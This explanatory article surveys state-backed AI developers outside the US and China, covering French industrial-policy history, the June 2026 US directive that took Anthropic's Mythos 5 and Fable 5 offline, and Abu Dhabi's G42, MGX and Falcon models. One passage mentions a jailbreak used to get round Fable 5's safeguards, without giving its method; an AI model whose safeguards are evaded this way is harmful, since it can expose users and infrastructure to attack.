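# State-backed national AI champions outside the United States and China

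## What a state-backed AI champion is

A state-backed AI champion is a company or laboratory that a government owns, funds, shelters or favours so that the country has its own AI developer. The idea comes from industrial policy, where a national champion is a firm that a government creates or protects so that the country can compete in an industry it cares about. American and Chinese companies make the most capable AI models, and governments elsewhere have to decide how far to rely on them. Some only rent foreign models, while others also fund a domestic developer, knowing that its models may well be weaker, because they want models that nobody abroad can take away.

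Nine cases cover most of the ways states back an AI champion: two in Abu Dhabi, and one each in Saudi Arabia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Russia. The goal is usually called "sovereign AI", meaning AI models, data and computing power that a country can use and control without another country's permission. People often use the term more loosely. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) uses "AI sovereignty" for a push to reduce reliance on foreign providers, which is a matter of degree. Nvidia, the American chip maker, markets its chips as the basis of sovereign AI, although buyers in some countries have needed a US export licence to get them.

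### Champions before AI

Between the end of the Second World War and the 1980s, many governments chose particular industries to promote. According to the French Treasury, South Korea and Japan wanted to catch up with the most advanced industrial countries, while France wanted to lead in certain sectors through champions big enough to compete abroad. In *Industrial Policies in France*, Cohen (2007) describes how the French state paid for research, passed the results to a chosen company, gave that company grants and public orders, and kept foreign competitors out until the company could sell on world markets. This method produced Airbus, the Ariane rocket and the high-speed train. The OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) describes two successes elsewhere. Brazil founded the aircraft maker Embraer as a government company in 1969, supported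 it with subsidies and preferential orders, and privatized it in 1994. Aircraft later became the country's top export. The South Korean government subsidized Hyundai at every step of its expansion into new industries and sometimes shielded it from foreign competition.

France's state-backed champion in computing did worse. In 1964 the American company General Electric bought control of Bull, the largest French computer maker. Soon afterwards the US government refused export licences for IBM and Control Data machines that France's atomic energy commission wanted for its work on a hydrogen bomb. President de Gaulle approved a national computer programme, Plan Calcul, in July 1966. Under the plan, the government set up the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) to build a powerful scientific computer "free from any American technological input". But CII began by making machines under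 licence from an American firm, Scientific Data Systems. The government spent more than $100 million on the plan in its first five years, but in 1971 IBM still held over half the market in almost every European country. A joint venture with Siemens and Philips collapsed, and in 1976 Bull's successor, Honeywell-Bull, absorbed CII.

Cohen gives two main reasons for the failure. First, most computer buyers were private businesses, so the state could not guarantee CII a market as it had for rockets and reactors, and it did not want to restrict IBM. Second, although the state financed the whole project, CII's private shareholders preferred to make commercial machines rather than the scientific ones for the military that the plan called for. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history written from the programme's archives, instead emphasises that officials had meant to create an ordinary industrial operation,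 but the government ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and client all at once. Cohen calls the state a marginal customer, but the two accounts can both be true, because government orders can matter a great deal to one company and still be a small part of the market it is supposed to win.

The French government nationalized Bull in 1982 and privatized it again in the 1990s, and the IT company Atos bought it in 2014. The state bought it back on 31 March 2026. Atos Group (2026) put the price at up to €404 million, of which €104 million is contingent, for a business with revenue of about €0.7 billion. AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026) reports that Bull builds machines for nuclear weapons development as well as for AI. The economy minister called the purchase a decisive step for "technological sovereignty". The part of the French computer industry that the state thought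 worth buying sixty years later makes supercomputers, whose main customers include governments, and this is roughly what one would expect from Cohen's account of CII.

The OECD roundtable's background note considers the case for creating national champions weak, and the case for protecting existing ones weak as well. Mergers undertaken to gain size have a mixed record, many innovations come from new entrants, and the note finds no evidence that foreign-owned companies bring fewer benefits than domestic ones. It is more favourable to public support for new activities, where nobody yet knows what will be profitable and private investors may hold back. Cohen judges the French policy a success overall but concedes that nobody can say what would have happened without it. He also quotes the economist Paul Seabright, who thinks governments are not necessarily worse than markets at picking winners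 but are much worse at ending projects that fail. Seabright also thinks champions suit the aircraft industry better than the computer industry.

AI models look more like computers on this point, because private businesses buy most of them and a model is out of date within months. But all of these judgements concern growth, productivity and consumer welfare. A government that wants insurance against losing access to a technology could rationally accept a poor return on its investment if the insurance were good.

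### Why governments want one

The oldest reason for backing a champion is industrial. Supporters argue that private money alone will not start a new sector, that a domestic company trains local workers and buys from local suppliers, and that subsidies attract researchers who could work anywhere.

Language is a newer reason, and more particular to AI. Developers train large models on text in which English predominates. A government whose citizens speak Arabic or Korean may doubt that a company in California will take much trouble over their language, their law or their version of history. (Some governments also have firm views about what a chatbot should tell their citizens, and a domestic developer is easier to instruct.)

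Governments also back AI champions for security reasons. Armed forces and intelligence services do not want to send secrets to servers run by a foreign company, and they want tools that will still work in a crisis. These concerns increasingly apply to civilian cyber defence too, since AI can help both attackers and defenders find weak points in a power grid's software.

The last reason is the fear of being cut off from AI chips and models. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI processors since 2022, but the risk of losing access to models was mostly hypothetical until the summer of 2026.

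### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had two frontier systems, meaning systems at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. Mythos 5 had powerful hacking abilities. Fable 5 was a general-use version of the same underlying model, with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. On 12 June, the company received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either system, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the directive covered the company's own foreign employees.

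The Commerce Department imposed the directive as an export control on national security grounds, and its terms did not restrict American users. But The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic could not tell foreign users from domestic ones in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its less powerful models stayed available.

Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. Some observers suspected that a grudge lay behind the order against the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to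 stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was. A grudge is arguably the more worrying explanation for a foreign government, because an ally can try to satisfy American security concerns but can do nothing about a quarrel between the White House and an American company.

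In late June, the Commerce Department let a small group of American cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the conditions were that the company would look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

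According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. On 16 July, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the country would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Developers would make it by training South Korea's existing sovereign models on security data. Analysts whom Park consulted thought a Korean frontier model would be much harder to build, because the country trails in software, computing capacity and experience of large-scale training.

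The interruption lasted 19 days and affected two models from one company. Most of the nine champions predate it, so it cannot explain why governments started them. A champion probably would not have helped much, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and a domestic model weaker than GPT-5.5 would have been of little use to a defender who had just lost access to Mythos 5.

Still, the order came without warning and made no exception for allies, and it was not entirely an isolated case. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch only on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, although Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing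 requirement. The Center is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of the administration, but the sequence of events it relies on is public. The administration has not published the "voluntary framework" that now governs releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article by the same author in the legal publication Lawfare, lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to allies deciding whether a champion is worth the cost.

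### Six ties between a state and a lab

"State-backed" can describe quite different relationships. It helps to separate six ties, any of which a government may have without the others:

- Ownership. The state holds shares, as the French state now holds all of Bull's.
- Control of the board or leadership. Officials or members of a ruling family run the company or choose who does: Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs the Abu Dhabi company G42.
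- Money and compute. The state pays for the work or supplies the processing power that training a model takes, as South Korea's government does for the teams in its model competition.
- State purchasing. Public bodies buy the product, sometimes under pressure: the agency in charge of Plan Calcul had the job of making French administrations use CII's machines.
- Favourable law. The state exempts the company from antitrust rules, blocks a foreign takeover or keeps rivals out, as South Korea at times did for Hyundai.
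- Power over foreign dealings. The state decides whom the company may sell to, buy from or take investment from. The US government used this power in June 2026.

Some instruments fit two of these categories. A golden share, for example, lets its holder veto certain decisions without owning much of the company, so it is formally a type of ownership but works as a means of control.

State ownership of a company does not guarantee state control. Cohen recounts that the French state owned the electricity utility EdF and had backed an all-French graphite-gas reactor design, but gave the design up under pressure from industrialists and the public services that had to use it. He adds that success weakens the state's control further, because once champions could sell abroad, their managers came to see government intervention as a threat to their cash flow and foreign alliances. Ownership did not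 guarantee independence from foreign companies either. In 1987 Bull, then state-owned, entered a joint venture with the American company Honeywell and the Japanese company NEC. State funding did not guarantee control at CII, where the state paid for everything but the private owners still built what they preferred.

The American case is the opposite. The US government neither owned Anthropic nor appointed its managers. As a customer, it had tried to get its way over the Pentagon contract, and the company had refused. Four months later it used export law, and the models were offline within hours. Export law thus gave the government far more power over Anthropic than being a customer had given it that same year. Officials could use that power to stop the company from serving foreigners, but it gave them no say in what the company built next, beyond any concessions they could extract in return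 for lifting the order.

### The nine cases by main tie

In most of the nine cases, the government has more than one tie to the developer. The table groups the cases by the tie, or combination of ties, that most influences what the developer does.

| Arrangement | Case | What the state has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government laboratory | Abu Dhabi: the Technology Innovation Institute, maker of the Falcon models | The developer is itself part of the government |
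| State-owned company | Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN | Ownership through the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund |
| Ruling-family control | Abu Dhabi: G42 and the investment company MGX | A chairman who is the president's brother and the national security adviser |
| Minority stake plus contracts | France: Mistral; Germany: Aleph Alpha | A small public shareholding and public orders in France; in Germany, chiefly public customers |
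| Competition for subsidy | South Korea; Japan in its first phase | Money and compute, which the government can withhold from the losers |
| Agreements with foreign labs | United Kingdom | Memoranda with American companies, and no ownership |
| Forced change of owner | Russia: Yandex | A sale in 2024 that moved the business from a Dutch parent company to Russian buyers |

Some cases fit their row only loosely. Russia's other developer, Sber, is a majority state-owned bank and could equally go in the same row as HUMAIN. Japan has since moved from spreading subsidies among many developers towards backing one national company. The United Kingdom differs from the other cases because the companies it has signed agreements with are not British-owned, and it is debatable whether such agreements give a country a champion at all.

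The cases also provide evidence relevant to a forecast about the United States and China. Once AI matches or exceeds human experts, both governments will need a lasting arrangement with their leading labs, which forecasters call the end state. Three candidates come up most often. Under nationalization, the government takes ownership or direct command of private labs. In a close partnership, the labs stay private but work with the government continuously on security, contracts and model releases, and officials have a regular say in what the labs do. Under arm's-length regulation, the labs also stay private, and the state acts on them only through general rules that apply to every company.

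## Abu Dhabi: G42 and MGX

G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It builds data centres and sells cloud computing and AI services. MGX, an investment company started in 2024, buys into AI developers, chip makers and data centres. Abu Dhabi's best-known AI models, Falcon and K2, come mainly from a government laboratory and a university. The emirate has instead used G42 and MGX to seek computing power at home and shares in leading AI labs abroad, both of which require American consent.

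### Who controls the two companies

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs both G42 and MGX. He is also a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets AI policy. He is involved both when the government negotiates for chips and when G42 receives them.

G42's ownership is less clear. Its known shareholders include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with about $385 billion. G42 does not publish how much each of them holds, or how much belongs to Tahnoon and his family. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes G42 as controlled by Tahnoon but does not give the size of any holding. Outsiders cannot tell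 whether he controls it as an owner or as the ruling family's appointee. The distinction makes little practical difference today, but it would matter if G42 sold a large block of shares or if the family replaced him.

MGX's founding partners are Mubadala and G42, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). Tahnoon led its board meeting in October 2026, according to *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (Al Bayan, 2026), which carries the state news agency's text. The other attendees it lists include Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and two senior G42 figures, the chief executive Peng Xiao and the American lawyer Martin Edelman. So a handful of people connect the emirate's security policy, oil wealth, data centres and foreign AI shares.

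### From Chinese suppliers to American ones

As it grew, G42 relied partly on Chinese technology, including Huawei equipment, and its investment fund held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials worried that a company with these ties could pass advanced US technology on to China. They could put pressure on G42 because exporting Nvidia's best chips to Abu Dhabi required a US licence.

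In December 2023 Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42. By February G42's fund had reported selling its Chinese holdings.

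Microsoft followed in April 2024, investing $1.5 billion for a minority stake. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Unusually for a private investment, the two companies gave binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments about security and about who could use the technology. American officials had helped negotiate these terms, which also committed G42 to removing Chinese equipment from its operations. Outsiders have few ways to check how completely it did so.

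The arrangement between the companies later became one between governments. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return, it would get Nvidia's chips and other advanced US technology.

### The campus

On 15 May 2025 in Abu Dhabi, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, presented a plan for a 10-square-mile AI campus with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. It would be the largest such campus outside the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42 the UAE's "national AI champion" and states that it will build the campus and operate it in partnership with American companies.

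The same announcement reserves the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The two governments also promised to tighten checks on customers' identities. G42 could therefore own a very large data centre but have only a limited say in who uses it. American companies get a base for serving the nearly half of humanity who live within 2,000 miles of the UAE.

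The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster whose cost The Straits Times puts at $30 billion. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank are also taking part. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models (presumably American ones).

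No part of the campus was known to be running in mid-November 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase was expected to start operating before the end of the year. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) gave no more precise date from G42 for the first 200 megawatts. A newswire release of 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described them as "supposed to be live this year". If G42 meets that target, 4 per cent of the planned 5 gigawatts will be open by the end of the year.

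The rest may look quite different from the plan. War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

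Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that Emirati officials were revising the project. Four of them expected a network of data centres spread across the country instead of the single campus. Officials were also considering air defences, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for military and other sensitive data. The first phase would go ahead at its existing site, with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Neither statement contradicts the sources, who had not claimed that work on the first phase had stopped.

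Electricity is another constraint. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The plan is to supply it from nuclear, solar and gas plants.

It is also unclear who will buy the output. Peng Xiao has described AI services as an export business that could reach four billion people, but EconoTimes points out that this is an estimate of potential reach, and G42 named no overseas customers in its announcement. The UAE government may be a surer customer. In April 2026 it set a goal of using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

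### The chip licences

The number of processors approved for G42 has been much smaller than planned. In May 2025 the press reported that the UAE could receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and gave Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN the same allowance. At roughly two kilowatts per processor, including its share of the server, 35,000 would draw about 70 megawatts, around a third of the capacity of the data centre's first 200-megawatt phase.

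The approval depended on security and reporting requirements. In a statement carried by TradeArabia, G42 said that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and had approval under Commerce Department guidelines. Peng Xiao added that G42 would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. The UAE's government has made a similar commitment. If the match is one for one, Abu Dhabi and its partners will spend roughly the cost of two gigawatts for each one they build in the UAE.

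Washington loosened the terms considerably on 10 July 2026. The new rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, and its text is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries and allowed named recipients there to receive AI chips without a licence. The terms differ a good deal from one recipient to another:

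| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods, including some military items | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Eligible for a licence exception | None set |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | Not covered | 6 April 2027, unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise |
| Eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI) and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Eligible for a licence exception | None set |
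| MGX | The Bureau "intends to favorably review" applications involving it | Not covered | None set |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless the Bureau approves the company by name | Approval needed, case by case | None set |

G42 has worse terms in its own country than OpenAI or Amazon do. Its permission lasts about nine months, and G42 and Core42 must apply for approval again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define becoming a US company. It could mean moving the legal headquarters, selling a majority of the shares to Americans, or something less drastic that the two governments have agreed in private.

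In July, G42 was considering selling some shares to US investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. In September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars. Either plan could help G42 meet the April deadline, or the company may just need money for a $30 billion construction project.

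Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's note, explains that the July rule widens exceptions for recipients the Bureau has approved by name and leaves the underlying controls in place. Much of the press coverage treated the rule as the end of licensing for the UAE. The Bureau currently enforces its worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips only against certain groups of countries, and the UAE was leaving those groups, which would have let any Emirati company buy the chips freely. The Bureau therefore added a clause, applying only to the UAE, that keeps the requirement in force.

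The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mostly military reasons for easing export controls on the UAE. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the chips as a reward for that help. The Bureau also mentions the UAE's promise to prevent diversion of US technology and its renewed commitment to matching investments.

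In November the Bureau also tightened controls on remote access to chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. If G42 sells a Chinese lab time on chips it already has, it could lose its next shipment.

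### MGX's stakes in American labs

Abu Dhabi's other route to frontier AI is to own part of the companies that make it. MGX closed a fund of about $49 billion in mid-2026. Investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports a target of over $100 billion in assets. Dina describes the fund as a reversal for an emirate that used to send its oil money abroad. The reversal is only partial, because some of the outside money also belongs to states: the investors included regional sovereign wealth funds as well as pension funds and other institutions.

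In a fund like this, the manager normally picks the investments and the other investors have little say. Outside money therefore lets Tahnoon's company direct far more capital than it could with Abu Dhabi's money alone. It also constrains MGX somewhat, since pension funds expect a return and could object if MGX gave up profits to serve Emirati foreign policy.

MGX holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. According to Al Bayan, directors at the October board meeting reviewed MGX's investments in SpaceX and in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion. MGX also has a share in a large data-centre campus planned in France.

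The sizes of the stakes are mostly secret, but if MGX had spent its whole $49 billion fund on Anthropic shares at the recent $965 billion valuation, those shares would amount to about 5 per cent of the company. MGX could hold more because it bought some shares earlier at lower prices, but nothing suggests that it is close to controlling any of the three labs.

A minority shareholder has a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. It may also have votes, but some shares carry none. The Anthropic shares that Mubadala bought in 2024 from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, for example, were non-voting. Large private investors often negotiate extra rights, such as regular financial information, the right to invest in later funding rounds or a seat on the board. MGX has not published its terms. American law discourages the more intrusive rights, because a foreign investor who gets a board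 seat or access to non-public technical information at a company with sensitive technology can trigger a national security review.

Owning shares in an AI lab does not entitle an investor to a copy of its model, guaranteed service or an exemption from US export law. MGX was already a shareholder in Anthropic when the company's models were withdrawn in June 2026, but the order against foreign users made no exception for shareholders or allies. Investing in a lab is a sensible hedge for an oil exporter because it may make Abu Dhabi richer if AI succeeds, but it would not keep hospital or military systems working during a dispute with Washington.

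Investors can also gain influence from money they have not yet given. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, and acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give the investors some soft power over the company. This danger is probably greatest while labs depend on a few very large private backers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing for possible stock market listings, which would let them raise money from almost anyone. Private investors' special rights also usually lapse when a company lists.

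### The dispute over World Liberty Financial

Money from Tahnoon's circle has also gone to World Liberty Financial, a Trump family company. It issues USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. In 2025 MGX used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the largest crypto exchange. A stablecoin's issuer invests the dollars it receives from buyers in safe assets such as Treasury bills and keeps the interest. At a 4 per cent yield, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year before costs, for as long as holders did not cash in their tokens.

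The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct link in January 2026. Four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million, with $187 million of the first payment going to Trump family entities. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, the two G42 figures who attend MGX's board meetings, took seats on World Liberty's board. Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce the AI campus within four months of the agreement.

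Critics see a conflict of interest, since the president's family was earning money from people who needed his permission to buy chips. The July 2026 rule revived the argument because a sentence in it favoured MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, condemned the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports.

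World Liberty said in response to the Journal's story that Trump had no part in the transaction and that the transaction had nothing to do with chips. Trump told reporters that he did not know about it and that his sons handled such things. The White House has maintained that there is no conflict of interest because Trump's children manage his assets.

Nobody has produced evidence of an explicit trade of chips for crypto money, and the US government's decisions have other possible explanations. The UAE had offered vast investment in 2025, and by July 2026 it had helped in a war. Even without a proven bribe, there was a conflict of interest, because the president's family plainly stood to gain from the decisions. The connection is also a risk for Abu Dhabi. If people in Washington come to see the chip arrangements as a favour from one president to his family's business partners, a later president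 will find it easier to end them.

### Who steers G42

One could see G42 as an instrument that Abu Dhabi's rulers control as they please. They put a member of the ruling family in charge, moved the company from Chinese suppliers to American ones within about two years, and obtained things in return that no company could have negotiated for itself. The July rule lifted restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes and opened up access to military goods. In exchange, the UAE provided, among other things, help in a war, which only a state can offer. On this view, the rulers traded some of G42's freedom for the country's wider interests, and the exchange favoured them.

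The argument that G42 operates only on Washington's terms rests on the details of those deals. American officials decide how many chips it gets and for how long, restrict whom it may serve, and expect it to either become an American company or ask again for chips. Tahnoon's position as head of G42 does not let him avoid these conditions, so the campus hardly counts as sovereign AI in the strict sense.

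American leverage over Abu Dhabi has limits. Chips that have already arrived will keep working if a licence lapses, until they break or become outdated. Abu Dhabi could also threaten to go back to Huawei, whose chips are worse but come without American conditions. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the 2025 deal was made, defended it by arguing that a refusal would push the Gulf towards China. The American labs also want Gulf money, though they may soon need it less.

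On balance, Abu Dhabi's dependence on the United States is real, though Abu Dhabi chose it knowingly. Its rulers decide what G42 tries to do, but the US government decides how much of that G42 can do. Their dealings so far have mostly suited both sides, so they reveal little about what would happen in a serious disagreement. The deadline of 6 April 2027 may reveal more. If G42, the UAE's national champion, does legally become an American company, US authorities will gain legal powers over it that extend well beyond its supply of chips.

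## Abu Dhabi: the Falcon models of a government laboratory

Falcon is a family of AI models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research laboratory in Abu Dhabi. While G42 mostly builds data centres for other companies' models, TII trains its own and releases most of them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2023 its largest model was among the best open models in the world. The newest Falcons are small, and several specialize in Arabic. Abu Dhabi's largest models now come from a state university.

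### A laboratory on the government's budget

TII is the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which the ruler of Abu Dhabi created by law in May 2020. Under that law, printed in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), ATRC answers to the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. The cabinet approves ATRC's strategy and annual budget, and the cabinet's chairman appoints ATRC's board and secretary-general. The law lists a yearly government appropriation first among ATRC's resources, which can also include grants and investment income, but it gives no sums.

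Unlike a state-owned company, ATRC has no shares that the government could sell. The government's ordinary financial and personnel rules apply to it, and the cabinet can change its functions or move it under another body. State-owned companies normally have to earn at least part of their funding, but ATRC's researchers can work for years without a paying customer, as long as the cabinet wants the work. The law also allows ATRC to set up companies, and these have brought TII's technology to market. AI71 sells AI products to businesses, and TradeArabia's *Three Abu Dhabi defence AI startups debut at Eurosatory Paris* (2026) describes three more companies that came out of the laboratory.

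The ruling family has set the agenda from the start. At ATRC's first board meeting in 2020, its chairman, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, chose seven research priorities for TII to carry out. The Abu Dhabi Media Office lists them as quantum technology, autonomous robotics, cryptography, advanced materials, digital security, directed energy and secure systems, with no mention of AI. Sheikh Khaled, a son of the UAE's president, has since become crown prince and chairman of the cabinet that approves ATRC's budget. Faisal Al Bannai was running the state defence group EDGE when he became ATRC's secretary-general, as EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020) shows.

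Since 2024 the AI council that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs has also had a say in the emirate's research. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law* lists Sheikh Khaled as his deputy and includes Al Bannai and G42's Peng Xiao among the members. How the two councils divide authority over TII is unclear from outside, but they share so many members that the question may not come up often.

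### Falcon-180B

TII began building the software for Falcon in August 2022 and started training that December, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes three models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). TII trained each of the two smaller models on 384 Nvidia A100 chips and the largest on up to 4,096, which it rented from Amazon's cloud. The funding and management were Emirati, but the chips and data centres were foreign, and most of the training text came from English web pages.

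TII released the 7- and 40-billion-parameter models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. It released Falcon-180B under its own stricter "responsible use" licence, which required companies to get TII's permission before selling access to the model as an online service.

Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon-180B the best open model and one of the world's three best language models, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million* (Kahn, 2024) supports the first claim, reporting that Falcon models regularly topped the performance and popularity rankings of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The evidence for the second claim was weaker. Falcon-180B came close to PaLM-2 Large on a set of language tasks, but the comparison with GPT-4 covered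 only a few tests. Almazrouei and colleagues also dealt mainly with raw models and left most of the work of turning them into useful assistants for later. Still, the result gave TII standing abroad, and in 2024 TII signed the Seoul safety commitments alongside the largest AI companies.

The final training run was probably cheap by a government's standards. The paper puts the computation at 43,500 petaflop-days, or about 6.7 million chip-hours if the chips ran at half their theoretical top speed. At $1.50 to $4 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $10 million and $27 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

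### Why the models shrank

No later Falcon has come near 180 billion parameters. TII instead trained much smaller models on much more text. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 2023 figures are from Almazrouei and colleagues, and the 2024 figures are from Middle East AI News' *TII launches world’s most powerful SLMs under 13B parameters*.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
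| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 214 |
| Falcon-40B | 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 25 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 2024 | 11 billion | 5.5 trillion | 500 |
| Falcon3-7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 |

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per training token. For Falcon3-7B, that gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, roughly a sixth of what Falcon-180B took. Whoever runs a model pays for every answer, and a small model is far cheaper to run, so it can make sense to train one for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost.

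TII said it made the change to widen access. Hakim Hacid, who leads its AI research, told Capacity's *Inside Falcon* that few people have high-end chips, so the team wanted models that run on consumer devices. Falcon-180B typically needs eight A100s, while some laptops can run Falcon 3 offline. *TII's Falcon 3 Family Now Runs Arabic at Inference Costs*, from the regional market website AI in Arabia, calls Falcon-180B a "research statement" that was too large to run economically outside the biggest data centres. The licence probably limited adoption too, because it restricted the companies best able to run such a large model. Several people who had built the early Falcons also left in 2023, though TII has not given that as a reason for the change.

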